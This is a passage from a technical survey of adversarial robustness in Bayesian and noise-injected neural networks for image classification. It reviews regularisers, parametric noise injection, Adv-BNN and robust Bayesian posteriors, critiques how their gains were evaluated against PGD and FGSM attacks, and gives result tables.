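Their figures do limit how large the gain could be. Robust accuracy cannot fall below zero, so the gain under PGD can be at most 0.04 points at 0.3 and 4.22 points at 0.16, compared with the 5.3 points that Zhang and colleagues reported at 0.16. The gain under FGSM may be partly real. At 0.16, accuracy with SEBR was 24.04% under the corrected attack, while Zhang and colleagues measured 8.97% without SEBR under the weaker attack. Unless correcting the attack raises the unregularised network's accuracy, a gain of about 15 points would remain, although only against a single-step attack.

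Using gradients from a single draw of the weights should have weakened the original attack more on the unregularised network, where the weights have larger standard deviations and the gradients are therefore noisier. The original comparison would then understate SEBR's benefit. The effect of the oversized steps is harder to predict because it depends on the shape of each network's loss.

Feng and colleagues re-evaluated only the MLP on MNIST, and they did not repeat the tests at smaller perturbation sizes, where the two networks could differ more. They therefore did not test whether the 10.5-point gain at 0.1 for the MLP on FashionMNIST holds under the corrected attack. That gain was the most consistent of the larger PGD gains and came with a loss of 5.6 points on unaltered images.

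## Regularising the randomness of the weights

SEBR reduces the spread of a BNN's weights as a side effect of lowering their spectral norms. Other regularisers act on the randomness directly. Some reduce it so that fewer sampled networks have extreme weights, which make a network react strongly to small changes in the input. Others keep it large or shape it to make it harder for an attacker to estimate a useful gradient.

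Several of these methods add random noise to a network's weights or hidden values without a prior or a KL term, so they are not Bayesian. As with a BNN, the attacker faces a gradient that changes with every draw, so results for injected noise are also relevant to BNNs.

| Method | What is random | Bayesian? | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-variance penalty | Weights | Yes | Make extreme weights rarer |
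| Information Bound regularisation | Weights | Yes | Limit what each layer retains about the input |
| Parametric Noise Injection | Weights or hidden values | No | Learn how much noise to add |
| Weight-Covariance Alignment | Inputs to the last layer | No | Put the noise where the last layer is sensitive to it |
| GradDiv | Any randomised network | Not necessarily | Make the networks' gradients point in different directions |
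| Structured activation noise | Hidden values in one layer | No | Put the noise where attacks change those values |

### What randomness can protect

With enough draws of the weights, the averaged prediction is a fixed function of the input. An attacker who also uses enough draws can estimate its gradient accurately, so noise that only hides the gradient no longer protects the model. The same problem arises when the defender uses a single draw for each prediction, because the probability that a random draw misclassifies x is also a fixed function of x, and the attacker can use many draws to raise that probability.

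Noise can give lasting protection only if it changes the averaged function. Suppose a network is correct everywhere along a line except in a strip 0.02 wide. If the noise shifts this strip from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 0.05, each point on the line falls inside the strip in at most about 16% of draws. The averaged prediction is then correct everywhere on the line, however many draws the attacker uses. But noise that shifts a boundary between two large regions left and right equally often does not help in this way, because the averaged boundary stays where it was.

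Däubener and Fischer compared networks with the same architecture but different amounts of randomness, using 100 draws for each attack. On Fashion-MNIST, at an ℓ2 perturbation size of 1.5, a variational BNN had a robust accuracy of 36.5%. A similar network trained by maximum likelihood reached 48.0%, with almost the same accuracy on unaltered images. The second network's gradients varied about three times as much between draws, but its average gradient was only 3% shorter, so its advantage doesn't seem to come from a flatter averaged function, at least near the original images. The attack took only one step, and both networks made highly confident predictions, so weak gradients could also explain part of the difference.

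### Penalising the variance of the weights

Ben Nasr, Freitas de Araujo-Filho and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Neural Network for Robust Automatic Modulation Classification*, used a variance penalty for a task in which a receiver identifies how a radio signal encodes its data. The simplest penalty of this kind adds λΣσ_i² to the negative ELBO, where σ_i is the standard deviation of weight i. If the prior has standard deviation s and the data say nothing about the weight, the best value satisfies

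$$\sigma_i^2 = \frac{1}{1/s^2 + 2\lambda}.$$

With s = 1 and λ = 1.5, σ_i falls from 1 to 0.5. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.5 would have the same effect on the spread, but it would also pull the mean weights more strongly towards zero.

Ben Nasr and colleagues also replaced the Gaussian prior with a sinh-arcsinh distribution. In its standard form, this distribution transforms a standard Gaussian variable Z:

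$$w = \sinh\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{arcsinh}(Z) + \nu}{\tau}\right).$$

The parameter ν controls skewness and τ controls the tails. The distribution is Gaussian when ν = 0 and τ = 1. With τ = 2, Z = 3 ends up only 2.3 times as far from zero as Z = 1, so extreme weights are rarer. With τ = 0.5, it ends up 6.7 times as far.

Ben Nasr and colleagues report that, for perturbations that are weak compared with the noise in the signal, their model was more robust than conventional classifiers to FGSM, PGD and AutoPGD, the adaptive version of PGD used in AutoAttack. A comparison with conventional classifiers cannot show how much of this robustness comes from the penalty rather than from the BNN or its prior.

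A smaller spread in the weights makes robustness easier to evaluate, because the attack requires fewer weight samples. But with no spread, a BNN is an ordinary network, so any remaining gain in robustness must come from its mean weights.

### Limiting the information in each layer

Zhang, Hua and colleagues, in *Information Bound and Its Applications in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), regularise the outputs of each layer instead of its weights. The same group had proposed SEBR two years earlier. In a mean-field layer with mean weights M_ij and standard deviations A_ij, output i for a given input x is Gaussian with

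$$\mu_i = \sum_j M_{ij}x_j, \qquad s_i^2 = \sum_j A_{ij}^2 x_j^2 .$$

The Information Bound is the KL divergence from this distribution to a standard Gaussian:

$$\mathrm{IB}(x) = \sum_i\left[-\log s_i + \frac{s_i^2 + \mu_i^2}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\right].$$

The printed equation leaves out the square on the mean, but the paper's algorithm includes it. The average of this quantity over inputs is an upper bound on the mutual information between the input and the layer's output. The regulariser adds λ times the average Information Bound to the negative ELBO.

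Unlike the ELBO's own KL term, this penalty contains the input x. Like that KL term with a standard Gaussian prior, it pulls each mean towards 0 and each standard deviation towards 1. It therefore shrinks the signal, and it increases the noise wherever the noise's standard deviation is below 1.

Zhang and colleagues tested the network at small ℓ∞ perturbation sizes. These are some of the robust accuracies under PGD, averaged over three runs:

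| Dataset | ε | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 1/255 | 82.04% | 83.30% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2/255 | 69.39% | 71.09% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4/255 | 41.92% | 40.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 63.05% | 63.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 15.54% | 16.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 0.16% | 0.40% |

They conclude that the penalty improves robustness to all the attacks, but robust accuracy fell in two of the 24 comparisons. The largest gain was 1.7 points. Only two comparisons, both on Fashion-MNIST at 1/255, showed a difference large enough to rule out any overlap between the runs with and without the penalty. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose by 0.2 to 1.1 points, which may explain some of the gain in robust accuracy.

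Zhang and colleagues do not state how many weight draws the attack used per step or test whether more draws would change the result. They also proposed penalising the variance of the Information Bound within each batch, so that the network retains more information about difficult images. They tested this version only on unaltered images, where it raised CIFAR-100 accuracy from 61.06% to 63.13%.

### Learning how much noise to inject

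Parametric Noise Injection (PNI), which Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, introduced, adds Gaussian noise to each weight v_i:

$$\tilde v_i = v_i + \alpha\,\eta_i, \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the weights in the layer, and α is a number learned for each layer. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.05 and α is 0.146, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0073. PNI can also add noise to the input or to hidden values.

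With noise on the weights, the network resembles a mean-field BNN in which all the weights in a layer share one standard deviation. But it has no KL term to penalise certainty, so ordinary training almost removes the noise. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the noise scale α fell from 0.25 to below 0.01 in every layer, and accuracy under PGD attack was zero. Rakin and colleagues therefore combined parametric noise injection (PNI) with adversarial training, weighting the losses on clean and attacked images equally.

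The results for this network at 8/255, with seven PGD steps, were:

| Training and testing | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 83.84% | 46.55% | 39.14% |
| With PNI, noise on during testing | 84.89% | 54.48% | 45.94% |
| With PNI, noise off during testing | 85.48% | 42.55% | 31.45% |

Rakin and colleagues argue that the noise regularises training and produces a more robust network. With the noise off, however, robust accuracy fell below that of adversarial training alone in six of the seven networks they compared. If the noise had made the network itself more robust, one might expect some of the gain to remain, so the result suggests that the gain comes from hidden gradients. This evidence is only indirect, because the noiseless network is not the same function as the average over noisy ones.

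The PNI paper tested its defence with up to 100 PGD steps. Accuracy levelled off after about 40 steps, and PNI kept its advantage. But more steps are a poor substitute for averaging the gradient over more draws of the weights at each step. Suppose that a pixel's average gradient is 0.2 times its standard deviation between draws. A sign-based step then moves the pixel in the right direction 58% of the time with one draw, and 84% of the time with 25. Extra steps do not make up for this difference because the projection stops the pixel at ε, and later steps often move it back.

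### PNI with averaged gradients

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, ran the missing test of PNI by comparing an attack that uses one noise draw per step with one that averages gradients over several draws. They trained a ResNet-50 on 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and fine-tuned DeiT-S, an image transformer, on all 1,000 classes. They trained both networks adversarially, with and without PNI. Both attacks used ten PGD steps and five restarts, and the second averaged gradients over 25 draws for ResNet-50 and five for DeiT-S. The table shows robust accuracy with one value of α per layer.

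| Network | ε | No noise | PNI, one draw | PNI, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| DeiT-S | 2/255 | 42.33% | 44.84% | 40.60% |
| DeiT-S | 4/255 | 27.24% | 31.07% | 25.90% |

For ResNet-50 at 4/255, a gain of 9.7 points became a loss of 6.4. Popovic and colleagues also tried separate noise levels for each channel or weight, and noise on hidden values. In all 16 combinations, PNI beat the baseline when PGD used one draw but did worse when PGD used averaged gradients. Under FGSM with averaged gradients, seven of the 16 kept a small gain. The losses for DeiT-S are small enough that chance errors over five restarts might partly explain them, since only the noisy network makes random mistakes.

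The noise may also have weakened the adversarial training. If noisy gradients produce weaker attacks during training, the network learns from easier images, which would make it more accurate on unaltered images and less robust to a good attack. The results fit this explanation, because PNI raised the clean accuracy of ResNet-50 from 78.12% to 82.02% at 4/255.

PNI had passed the check for all five signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues listed. Popovic and colleagues therefore recommend adding an attack with averaged gradients to the check. They did not repeat the original CIFAR-10 experiments, so the size of any real gain there is unknown.

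### Aligning the noise with the last layer

Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2020), in *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, derived their regulariser from a bound on the damage an attack can do. Their network adds Gaussian noise z, with a learned covariance matrix Σ, to the features f(x) that enter the last layer. With two classes, its output is

$$h(x) = w^{\top}(f(x) + z) + b, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma).$$

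The bound follows in three steps:

1. The noise changes the output by wᵀz, which is Gaussian with standard deviation s = √(wᵀΣw). If the noiseless network is correct by a margin m, the noisy one is wrong with probability Φ(−m/s), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian.
2. An attack that lowers the noiseless margin by at most Δ raises this probability to at most Φ((Δ − m)/s).
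3. The slope of Φ is never steeper than 1/√(2π), so the increase in the probability of an error is at most

$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2\pi\,w^{\top}\Sigma w}} .$$

More noise in the direction of w therefore lowers the bound. For C classes, the training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} - \sum_{i=1}^{C}\log\big(w_i^{\top}\Sigma w_i\big) + \text{a penalty on large } w \text{ and } \Sigma,$$

where the first term is the usual classification loss. Without the last term, training could increase the noise without limit.

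The bound limits the increase in errors rather than their total. Suppose that m = 1 and Δ = 1.5:

| s | Errors before the attack | Errors after the attack | Increase (points) | Bound (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 84% | 82 | 120 |
| 2 | 31% | 60% | 29 | 30 |

The larger noise reduces the damage from the attack partly because it makes the network wrong more often before the attack. Training can avoid these errors by increasing the margin, but if it scales up the features to do this, Δ also grows.

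This noise enters the last layer linearly, so it cancels when the defender averages the outputs of many draws, leaving the output of the noiseless network. In the example, the attack lowers the margin to −0.5. With s = 2, a single draw is still correct 40% of the time, but the average is wrong. Any lasting benefit must come from the features and weights that the network learns while training with noise.

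Eustratiadis and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and attacked it at 8/255, with ten steps for PGD. It had a clean accuracy of 93.2%, almost the same as an ordinary network. The robust accuracies were:

| Model and test | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 14.9% | 3.9% |
| Aligned noise, gradients from one draw | 82.9% | 75.1% |
| Aligned noise, gradients averaged over 50 draws | 77.6% | 71.4% |
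| Aligned noise, defender averages the outputs of ten draws | 70.3% | 68.8% |

The gain therefore persisted when the attack used many more draws. Eustratiadis and colleagues found that using more than about 40 draws made no further difference. Even so, 71.4% would be a remarkable result for a network trained without adversarial training. It is only about two points below the top network on RobustBench, though that network faced a stronger attack.

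Other tests in the paper suggest that PGD was too weak. With 100 restarts, accuracy under PGD fell only from 73.2% at ε = 1/255 to 69.7% at ε = 16/255. At 8/255, the gradient-free Square Attack reduced accuracy to 49.0%, compared with 71.2% for PGD. On the ordinary network, PGD was the stronger attack, reducing accuracy to 0%, compared with 6.0% for Square Attack.

Some of Square Attack's success may be due to the model's chance errors during a long search. These errors would occur even with tiny perturbations, which would fit the similar accuracies of 51.7% at 1/255 and 48.8% at 16/255. Retesting each final image with new noise would show how much of the success is due to chance.

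To rule out gradient masking, Eustratiadis and colleagues compared PGD with an attack that changes only a few pixels, rather than with Square Attack. They also searched at random for adversarial examples near each of 100 images, but they chose only images on which FGSM had already fooled the model. They should have used images on which FGSM had failed.

### Scattering the gradients

Some regularisers are designed to make the sampled networks vulnerable in different directions. Lee, Kim and Lee (2021) note in *GradDiv* that many randomised defences fail against attacks that use averaged gradients. They found that these attacks are less effective when the gradients of the sampled networks are more scattered, so they regularise the network to increase this scatter.

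A common measure of how closely M gradients g_i agree in direction is

$$R = \left\|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|_2}\right\|_2 .$$

R is 1 if all the gradients point the same way and 0 if they cancel. Lowering R has two effects, only one of which can last. Suppose the gradient of every sampled network's margin has length 1 and R is 0.1 over the whole posterior. The variance of the gradients is then 99 times the squared length of their average. If the defender uses the exact average, the earlier approximation for the attack angle gives a cosine between the attacker's estimate and the best direction of about 0.30 with ten draws, 0.71 with 100 and 0.95 with 1,000. The attacker can therefore overcome this part of the protection by using more draws, which only requires more computation.

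The lasting effect is that the average gradient has a length of only 0.1, so a small perturbation in the best direction lowers the averaged margin a tenth as fast as it could lower a single network's. The model may still not be robust, because the gradients may become longer as their directions spread, and they may align again a short distance from the original image. A convincing test would therefore need many attack steps as well as many draws of the weights.

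In *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), Bender and colleagues applied a related idea to BNNs, using penalties that encourage diversity in how the output responds to the input. They reported strong robustness on MNIST without adversarial training, but black-box attacks did more damage than white-box ones, and they acknowledged that their method might be obfuscating gradients. When they added attacked images prepared before training, black-box and white-box accuracy became about equal. Black-box accuracy was still fair without these images, which suggests that some of the gain may be real.

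### Noise based on the effects of attacks

More recent work returns to the shape of the noise. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) took the idea from the variable responses of neurons in the brain. They built their noise in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Attack the training images and record how the hidden values in one layer change.
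3. Compute the covariance matrix of these changes and rescale it to a chosen average variance.
4. Add Gaussian noise with this covariance to the layer, freeze the weights up to that point, and retrain the later layers on clean images.

They compared this full covariance matrix with a diagonal one, which removes the correlations, and with equal, independent noise on every hidden value. All three had the same average variance. The robust accuracies of a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.16 were:

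| Attack | Full covariance | Diagonal | Equal noise | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| PGD | 35% | 13% | 9% | 0% |
| Square Attack | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |

The correlations made a large difference under the gradient attacks but not under Square Attack. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) had concluded that robustness does not depend on the type of noise. It also reported that adding a small amount of noise only during testing reduced one network to random guessing, which supports retraining the later layers with noise.

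Preble and colleagues do not report averaging the attacker's gradients over noise draws, so it is unclear how much of this gain would remain against an attack that did. The full covariance matrix concentrates the noise in the directions in which attacks change the hidden values. Training with such noise could move the decision boundary further from the data, which would still protect the network against an attack that averaged gradients. The noise could also make the gradient harder to estimate in the directions the attacker needs. Repeating the attack with more noise draws per step would help distinguish these two effects.

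The covariance matrix could also be computed from images with random Gaussian noise instead of adversarial images. At ε = 0.18 under AutoPGD, this gave a robust accuracy of 33%, compared with 25% for a matrix computed from AutoPGD images. Stronger noise improved robustness to large perturbations but lowered accuracy on unaltered images. Preble and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept. Adversarial training did better in their comparison, with 74% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.1, compared with 57% for structured noise.

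## Adversarial training of Bayesian networks

Adversarial training has usually improved robustness more than a regulariser alone, as it did in the SEBR experiments. Combining it with a BNN raises two problems. First, one must choose whether the attack targets each sampled network or their average. Second, the likelihood does not describe how the attacked images are generated, so it is unclear whether the trained distribution is still a posterior.

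### A case that can be solved by hand

In linear regression, the worst attack has a formula. The model predicts θᵀx, and the residual is r = y − θᵀx. An attacker who adds a perturbation of ℓ2 length at most ε can move the prediction by at most ε‖θ‖ in either direction. The worst choice moves the prediction away from y, so the squared error becomes

$$(|r| + \varepsilon\|\theta\|)^2 = r^2 + 2\varepsilon|r|\,\|\theta\| + \varepsilon^2\|\theta\|^2 .$$

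When the residual is 1, ε = 0.1 and θ = (3, 4), which has length 5, the perturbation raises the squared error from 1 to 2.25. It points along θ or directly against it.

Adversarial training minimises the sum of these worst-case errors over n training points:

$$\sum_i r_i^2 \;+\; 2\varepsilon\|\theta\|\sum_i |r_i| \;+\; n\varepsilon^2\|\theta\|^2 .$$

The last term is the ridge regression penalty. The middle term also penalises large weights, but its strength depends on the data because it grows with the residuals. Both penalties grow with the number of training points, so their influence, unlike that of a prior, does not weaken with more data.

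### The adversarially robust posterior

Sabanayagam, Tsuchida and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression*, put this worst-case error into Bayes' rule. If the noise has variance σ², their robust posterior is

$$q_\varepsilon(\theta) \;\propto\; p(\theta)\,\exp\!\Big[-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (|r_i| + \varepsilon\|\theta\|)^2\Big].$$

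Setting ε = 0 gives the ordinary posterior. They also derived the worst-case loss for related models such as logistic regression, which requires comparing only the attack that raises the linear output the most with the one that lowers it the most.

Suppose there are 1,000 training points, with ε = 0.1, a noise variance of 1, a standard Gaussian prior and an average absolute residual of 0.8. At ‖θ‖ = 1, the prior lowers the log posterior by 0.5, the ridge term by 5 and the middle term by 80. The weights still change only modestly because the data also have a strong influence. With one standardised input and a least-squares coefficient of 1, the robust posterior peaks at about 0.92.

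This posterior assumes a stronger attacker than a real one. Each θ faces the perturbation that is worst for that θ, but an attacker of the averaged prediction must choose one perturbation for all the draws. If θ = 3 and θ = −3 are equally likely, each draw is easy to attack, but their average prediction is zero under any perturbation.

Sabanayagam and colleagues compared the two posteriors on seven regression datasets with standardised variables, using a self-tuning version of HMC to draw the weights. They used ε = 0.1 both for training and for the attack. The table shows the average negative log-likelihood on test data, where lower is better:

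| Dataset | Clean, ordinary | Clean, robust | Attacked, ordinary | Attacked, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 1.159 | 1.173 | 1.254 | 1.218 |
| Air foil | 1.166 | 1.169 | 1.219 | 1.218 |
| Air quality | 0.967 | 0.967 | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| Car fuel use | 1.023 | 1.023 | 1.055 | 1.047 |
| California house prices | 1.119 | 1.127 | 1.191 | 1.177 |
| Energy efficiency of buildings | 0.971 | 0.973 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
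| Wine quality | 1.234 | 1.232 | 1.270 | 1.263 |

The robust posterior did better under attack on every dataset, but the gains are small. Only the gains on abalone and California house prices clearly exceed the variation between the five random seeds. On clean data, the robust posterior was slightly worse on five datasets and slightly better on two. Sabanayagam and colleagues suggest that Bayesian models may not always face the severe trade-off between accuracy and robustness that other models do. The table is weak evidence for this, because the attack is mild and the comparison omits a network with one fixed weight vector trained on the same worst-case loss.

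### What the PAC-Bayesian bound guarantees

Sabanayagam and colleagues also derived guarantees for new data. They call these certificates, but the guarantees do not cover individual inputs. They come from PAC-Bayesian theory, which bounds the expected loss of a distribution over models. For loss under attack, the bound has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\text{loss on new data}] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_q[\text{training loss}] + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + \log(1/\beta)}{n} + C .$$

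The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − β over the choice of training data. Because of the KL term, a posterior far from the prior needs more data for an equally good guarantee. The constant C depends on how much the loss varies between inputs and does not shrink as n grows.

The constant C can make the bound very loose. In a test on artificial data, Sabanayagam and colleagues used five input variables, a noise variance of 1/9, a prior variance of 0.01 and true coefficients with a squared length of 0.5. If the inputs have a mean squared length of 1 and ε is 0.1, their formula gives C ≈ 7.6, while the true coefficients have an expected loss under attack of about 0.5. The formula also contains the length of the true coefficient vector, which is unknown for real data, and the bound applies only when the prior variance is small compared with the noise variance.

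They describe their bounds as the first rigorous PAC-Bayesian bounds for adversarial robustness. This claim is too broad, because *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) had already given such bounds for classifiers that combine the votes of many models, and found them tight enough to be informative. The 2021 paper does not contradict the narrower claim that the bounds are the first for an adversarial version of Bayesian linear regression.

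### Adv-BNN

A neural network has no formula for the worst perturbation, so training has to search for it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, did this for mean-field variational inference by putting the worst-case perturbation inside the ELBO:

$$\max_q \;\sum_i \min_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\big[\log p(y_i \mid x_i + \eta_i, w)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big).$$

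The minimum is outside the expectation, so each image gets one perturbation that has to work against the whole distribution of networks. Each training step works as follows:

1. Run PGD on a batch of images, with a new draw of the weights at every PGD step.
2. Draw another set of weights and compute the cross-entropy loss on the attacked images.
3. Add the KL term, divided by the number of training images and multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1.
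4. Update the mean and standard deviation of every weight.

The attack in the first step increases the networks' average loss, which is the right objective because the same average appears in the ELBO. With one draw per step, however, the gradient is noisy, so the network may learn from weaker attacks than intended.

Liu and colleagues introduced the factor in the third step because the full KL term can be too strong for a small dataset or a large network. A factor of 0.1 has the same effect as counting every training image ten times, which departs from Bayes' rule even without an attack.

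They expected random weights to complement adversarial training, which, to first order, penalises the slope of the loss at the training images. On complex data such as CIFAR-10, the slope can still be steep at test images, and they hoped randomness would reduce it there.

They tested Adv-BNN on CIFAR-10 and two datasets with larger images. STL-10 has 5,000 training photographs of 96 × 96 pixels, and ImageNet-143 is a subset of ImageNet with 18,073 training images of 64 × 64 pixels. The baseline was an ordinary network with adversarial training. The robust accuracies under PGD were:

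| Dataset | ε (ℓ∞) | Adversarial training | Adv-BNN | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 80.3% | 79.7% | −0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 58.3% | 68.7% | 10.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 31.1% | 45.4% | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.07 | 10.3% | 18.6% | 8.3 |
| STL-10 | 0 | 63.2% | 59.9% | −3.3 |
| STL-10 | 0.035 | 27.4% | 37.6% | 10.2 |
| STL-10 | 0.07 | 7.0% | 21.1% | 14.1 |
| ImageNet-143 | 0 | 48.7% | 47.3% | −1.4 |
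| ImageNet-143 | 0.004 | 37.6% | 43.8% | 6.2 |
| ImageNet-143 | 0.01 | 23.0% | 39.3% | 16.3 |
| ImageNet-143 | 0.02 | 7.5% | 24.6% | 17.1 |

A BNN without adversarial training was no more robust than an ordinary network, which agrees with the later benchmark by Feng and colleagues. A perturbation made for one of these networks did about 85% as much damage to the other as a direct attack. Between the different defended networks, this figure was about 50% to 60%.

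Liu and colleagues checked whether their attack was strong enough by raising the number of PGD steps to 1,000, and accuracy hardly changed after 20. They argued that the noise in the gradients cancels over many steps. But the attack still drew only one set of weights per step, and later tests of Parametric Noise Injection showed that results from such attacks can be misleading.

### Attacking Adv-BNN with averaged gradients

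Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, reproduced the reported STL-10 accuracies with the published code and models. He then averaged the gradient over several weight draws at each step of the attack. He also adjusted the ordinary network's training settings to get a more robust baseline, and trained a new Adv-BNN with averaged gradients in its training attack. All the attacks ran for 150 steps, and each BNN prediction averaged 40 draws.

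| Network | Clean | ε = 0.035, one draw | ε = 0.035, averaged | ε = 0.07, one draw | ε = 0.07, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, adversarial training | 53.9% | 30.6% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Adv-BNN | 59.9% | 37.6% | 30.3% | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN trained with averaged gradients | 53.2% | 38.2% | 31.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

The ordinary network has no random weights, so it needs only one kind of attack. At ε = 0.035, Adv-BNN's original gain of 10.2 points becomes a loss of 0.3, because the better attack removes 7.3 points and the more robust baseline removes 3.2. At ε = 0.07, a gain of 14.1 points becomes a loss of 2.2, mostly because of the better attack.

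On this evidence, adversarial training explains nearly all of Adv-BNN's robustness. But the new baseline classifies only 53.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 59.9% for Adv-BNN and 63.2% for the original baseline. The two baselines, both ordinary networks, strike different balances between accuracy and robustness. Linear interpolation between them suggests that an ordinary network with Adv-BNN's clean accuracy would have a robust accuracy of about 28.5% at ε = 0.035 and 8.4% at ε = 0.07, compared with 30.3% and 8.6% for Adv-BNN. Adv-BNN may therefore have an advantage of about 2 points at the smaller ε, but this estimate uses only two networks, which Liu and colleagues and Zimmermann tested separately.

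Even that gain may be overstated, because two problems affect only the BNNs. Zimmermann attacked them by averaging the gradients of the separate losses, which is a weaker attack than using the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. He also does not state how many draws he averaged or whether more would have lowered accuracy further.

Training Adv-BNN with the stronger attack gave the highest robust accuracy at both perturbation sizes, beating the ordinary network by 0.6 and 2.6 points. Zimmermann accepts that the choice of training settings could explain this lead. Problems in the published code kept him from testing CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-143, so his results do not directly refute the larger gains reported there, although the attack used to measure those gains had the same fault.

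### Draws that collapse onto one mode

Adv-BNN's advantage may be small because all its draws come from one region of good weights, so they may share most of their weaknesses.

Variational inference encourages this collapse. Suppose that the posterior for one weight has two equally probable modes, at −5 and +5, each a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. A single Gaussian that matches one mode exactly has a KL divergence from the posterior of log 2, or about 0.69. The best Gaussian centred between the modes has a divergence of about 3.3, because it puts much of its probability in the gap, where the posterior is almost zero. Minimising the divergence therefore favours a Gaussian that covers only one mode. A method that trains several networks at once can collapse in the same way if the networks all start close together and nothing keeps them apart.

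*Bayesian Learning with Information Gain Provably Bounds Risk for a Robust Adversarial Defense* (Doan et al., 2022) combines adversarial training with a method for keeping the sampled networks on different modes, and adds a term that encourages the network to gain similar information from a clean image and its attacked version. The mutual information between the label and the weights is a natural measure of the information gained. If the sampled networks agree on the clean image but disagree on the attacked one, the two values differ and the training loss rises.

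Matching the two values is not enough for robustness, because the mutual information is also close to zero when all the networks confidently choose the same wrong class. The classification loss on attacked images has to prevent this. Keeping the networks apart also makes their gradients vary more, so testing such a method requires more weight draws per attack step than testing Adv-BNN.

### The attacker as a noisy channel

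Adversarial training uses a single worst-case perturbation of each input. *A unifying Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) instead treats the attacker's behaviour as uncertain and models it with a "channel", a probability distribution p(x′ | x, w) over altered versions x′ of a clean input x. The channel can depend on the network's weights w because the attacker may know them. It might add Gaussian noise, run PGD and add noise to the result, or choose at random between several attacks. It can also be a second neural network that learns to produce perturbations.

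The framework leads to two defences. The first, applied when the model is in use, treats the clean input as unknown, infers which clean inputs could have led to x′, and averages the predictions for them. In the simplest version, the candidates are the stored training inputs, weighted by how likely the channel is to turn each one into x′. If the channel is Gaussian and the only two candidates are one and three standard deviations from x′, their weights are 98% and 2%.

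A fuller version also gives more weight to the sampled networks that best explain x′. Both versions need the channel's probability density. This is easy to compute for Gaussian noise but not for an attack like PGD, where one can only run the attack and observe the result. Arce and colleagues therefore do not develop this defence for realistic attacks on high-dimensional data.

The second defence acts during training. It assumes that each training label was produced from an attacked version of the image, and averages the likelihood over the channel:

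$$p_R(w \mid D) \;\propto\; p(w)\prod_i \mathbb{E}_{x'_i \mid x_i, w}\big[p(y_i \mid x'_i, w)\big].$$

For variational training, Arce and colleagues replace the logarithm of this average with the average of the logarithm, which by Jensen's inequality is never larger. The objective is then the usual ELBO with attacked images drawn from the channel.

This replacement changes which networks the training favours. As an example, take a channel that leaves an image unchanged with probability 0.4 and attacks it with probability 0.6. A fragile network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 on the clean image and 0.05 on the attacked one. A sturdier network gives it 0.80 and 0.70. The table shows how strongly one training image favours the sturdier network:

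| Training objective | Weight of the sturdier network relative to the fragile one |
|---|---|
| Clean image only | 0.84 |
| Average likelihood over the channel | 1.8 |
| Average log-likelihood over the channel | 4.5 |
| Worst case only | 14 |

Under the exact average, a network can offset failures under attack by doing well on clean images. The logarithm penalises confident mistakes more heavily, so the approximation emphasises robustness more than the model it approximates.

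Several earlier methods are special cases. Standard adversarial training corresponds to a channel that always applies the worst perturbation, a flat prior and a single best weight vector. Keeping the whole distribution over weights instead gives the robust posterior of Sabanayagam and colleagues. The defence for models in use reduces to randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, when the channel is Gaussian, the weights are fixed and no possible clean input is preferred over another.

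### Tests of the channel defence

Arce and colleagues tested the training defence with mean-field inference on MNIST and on regression problems, using small networks. For MNIST, they added Gaussian noise to every image in each batch and also applied one of three one-step attacks, with an ℓ2 length of 1, to 60% of the images. One attack raised the cross-entropy, another reduced the margin between classes, and the third targeted the entropy of the prediction. For regression, they used a single attack on the squared error.

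They report that their defence was more robust and better calibrated than standard adversarial training, in tests that included PGD+. They also found that training on a mixture of attacks can protect against kinds of attack not in the mixture. However, their adversarial-training baseline used only one-step attacks, so the comparison cannot show that the channel defence beats adversarial training with PGD, the usual standard. Part of the gain could also come from the variety of the training attacks, which could help an ordinary network too. Training an ordinary network on the same mixture would measure that part.

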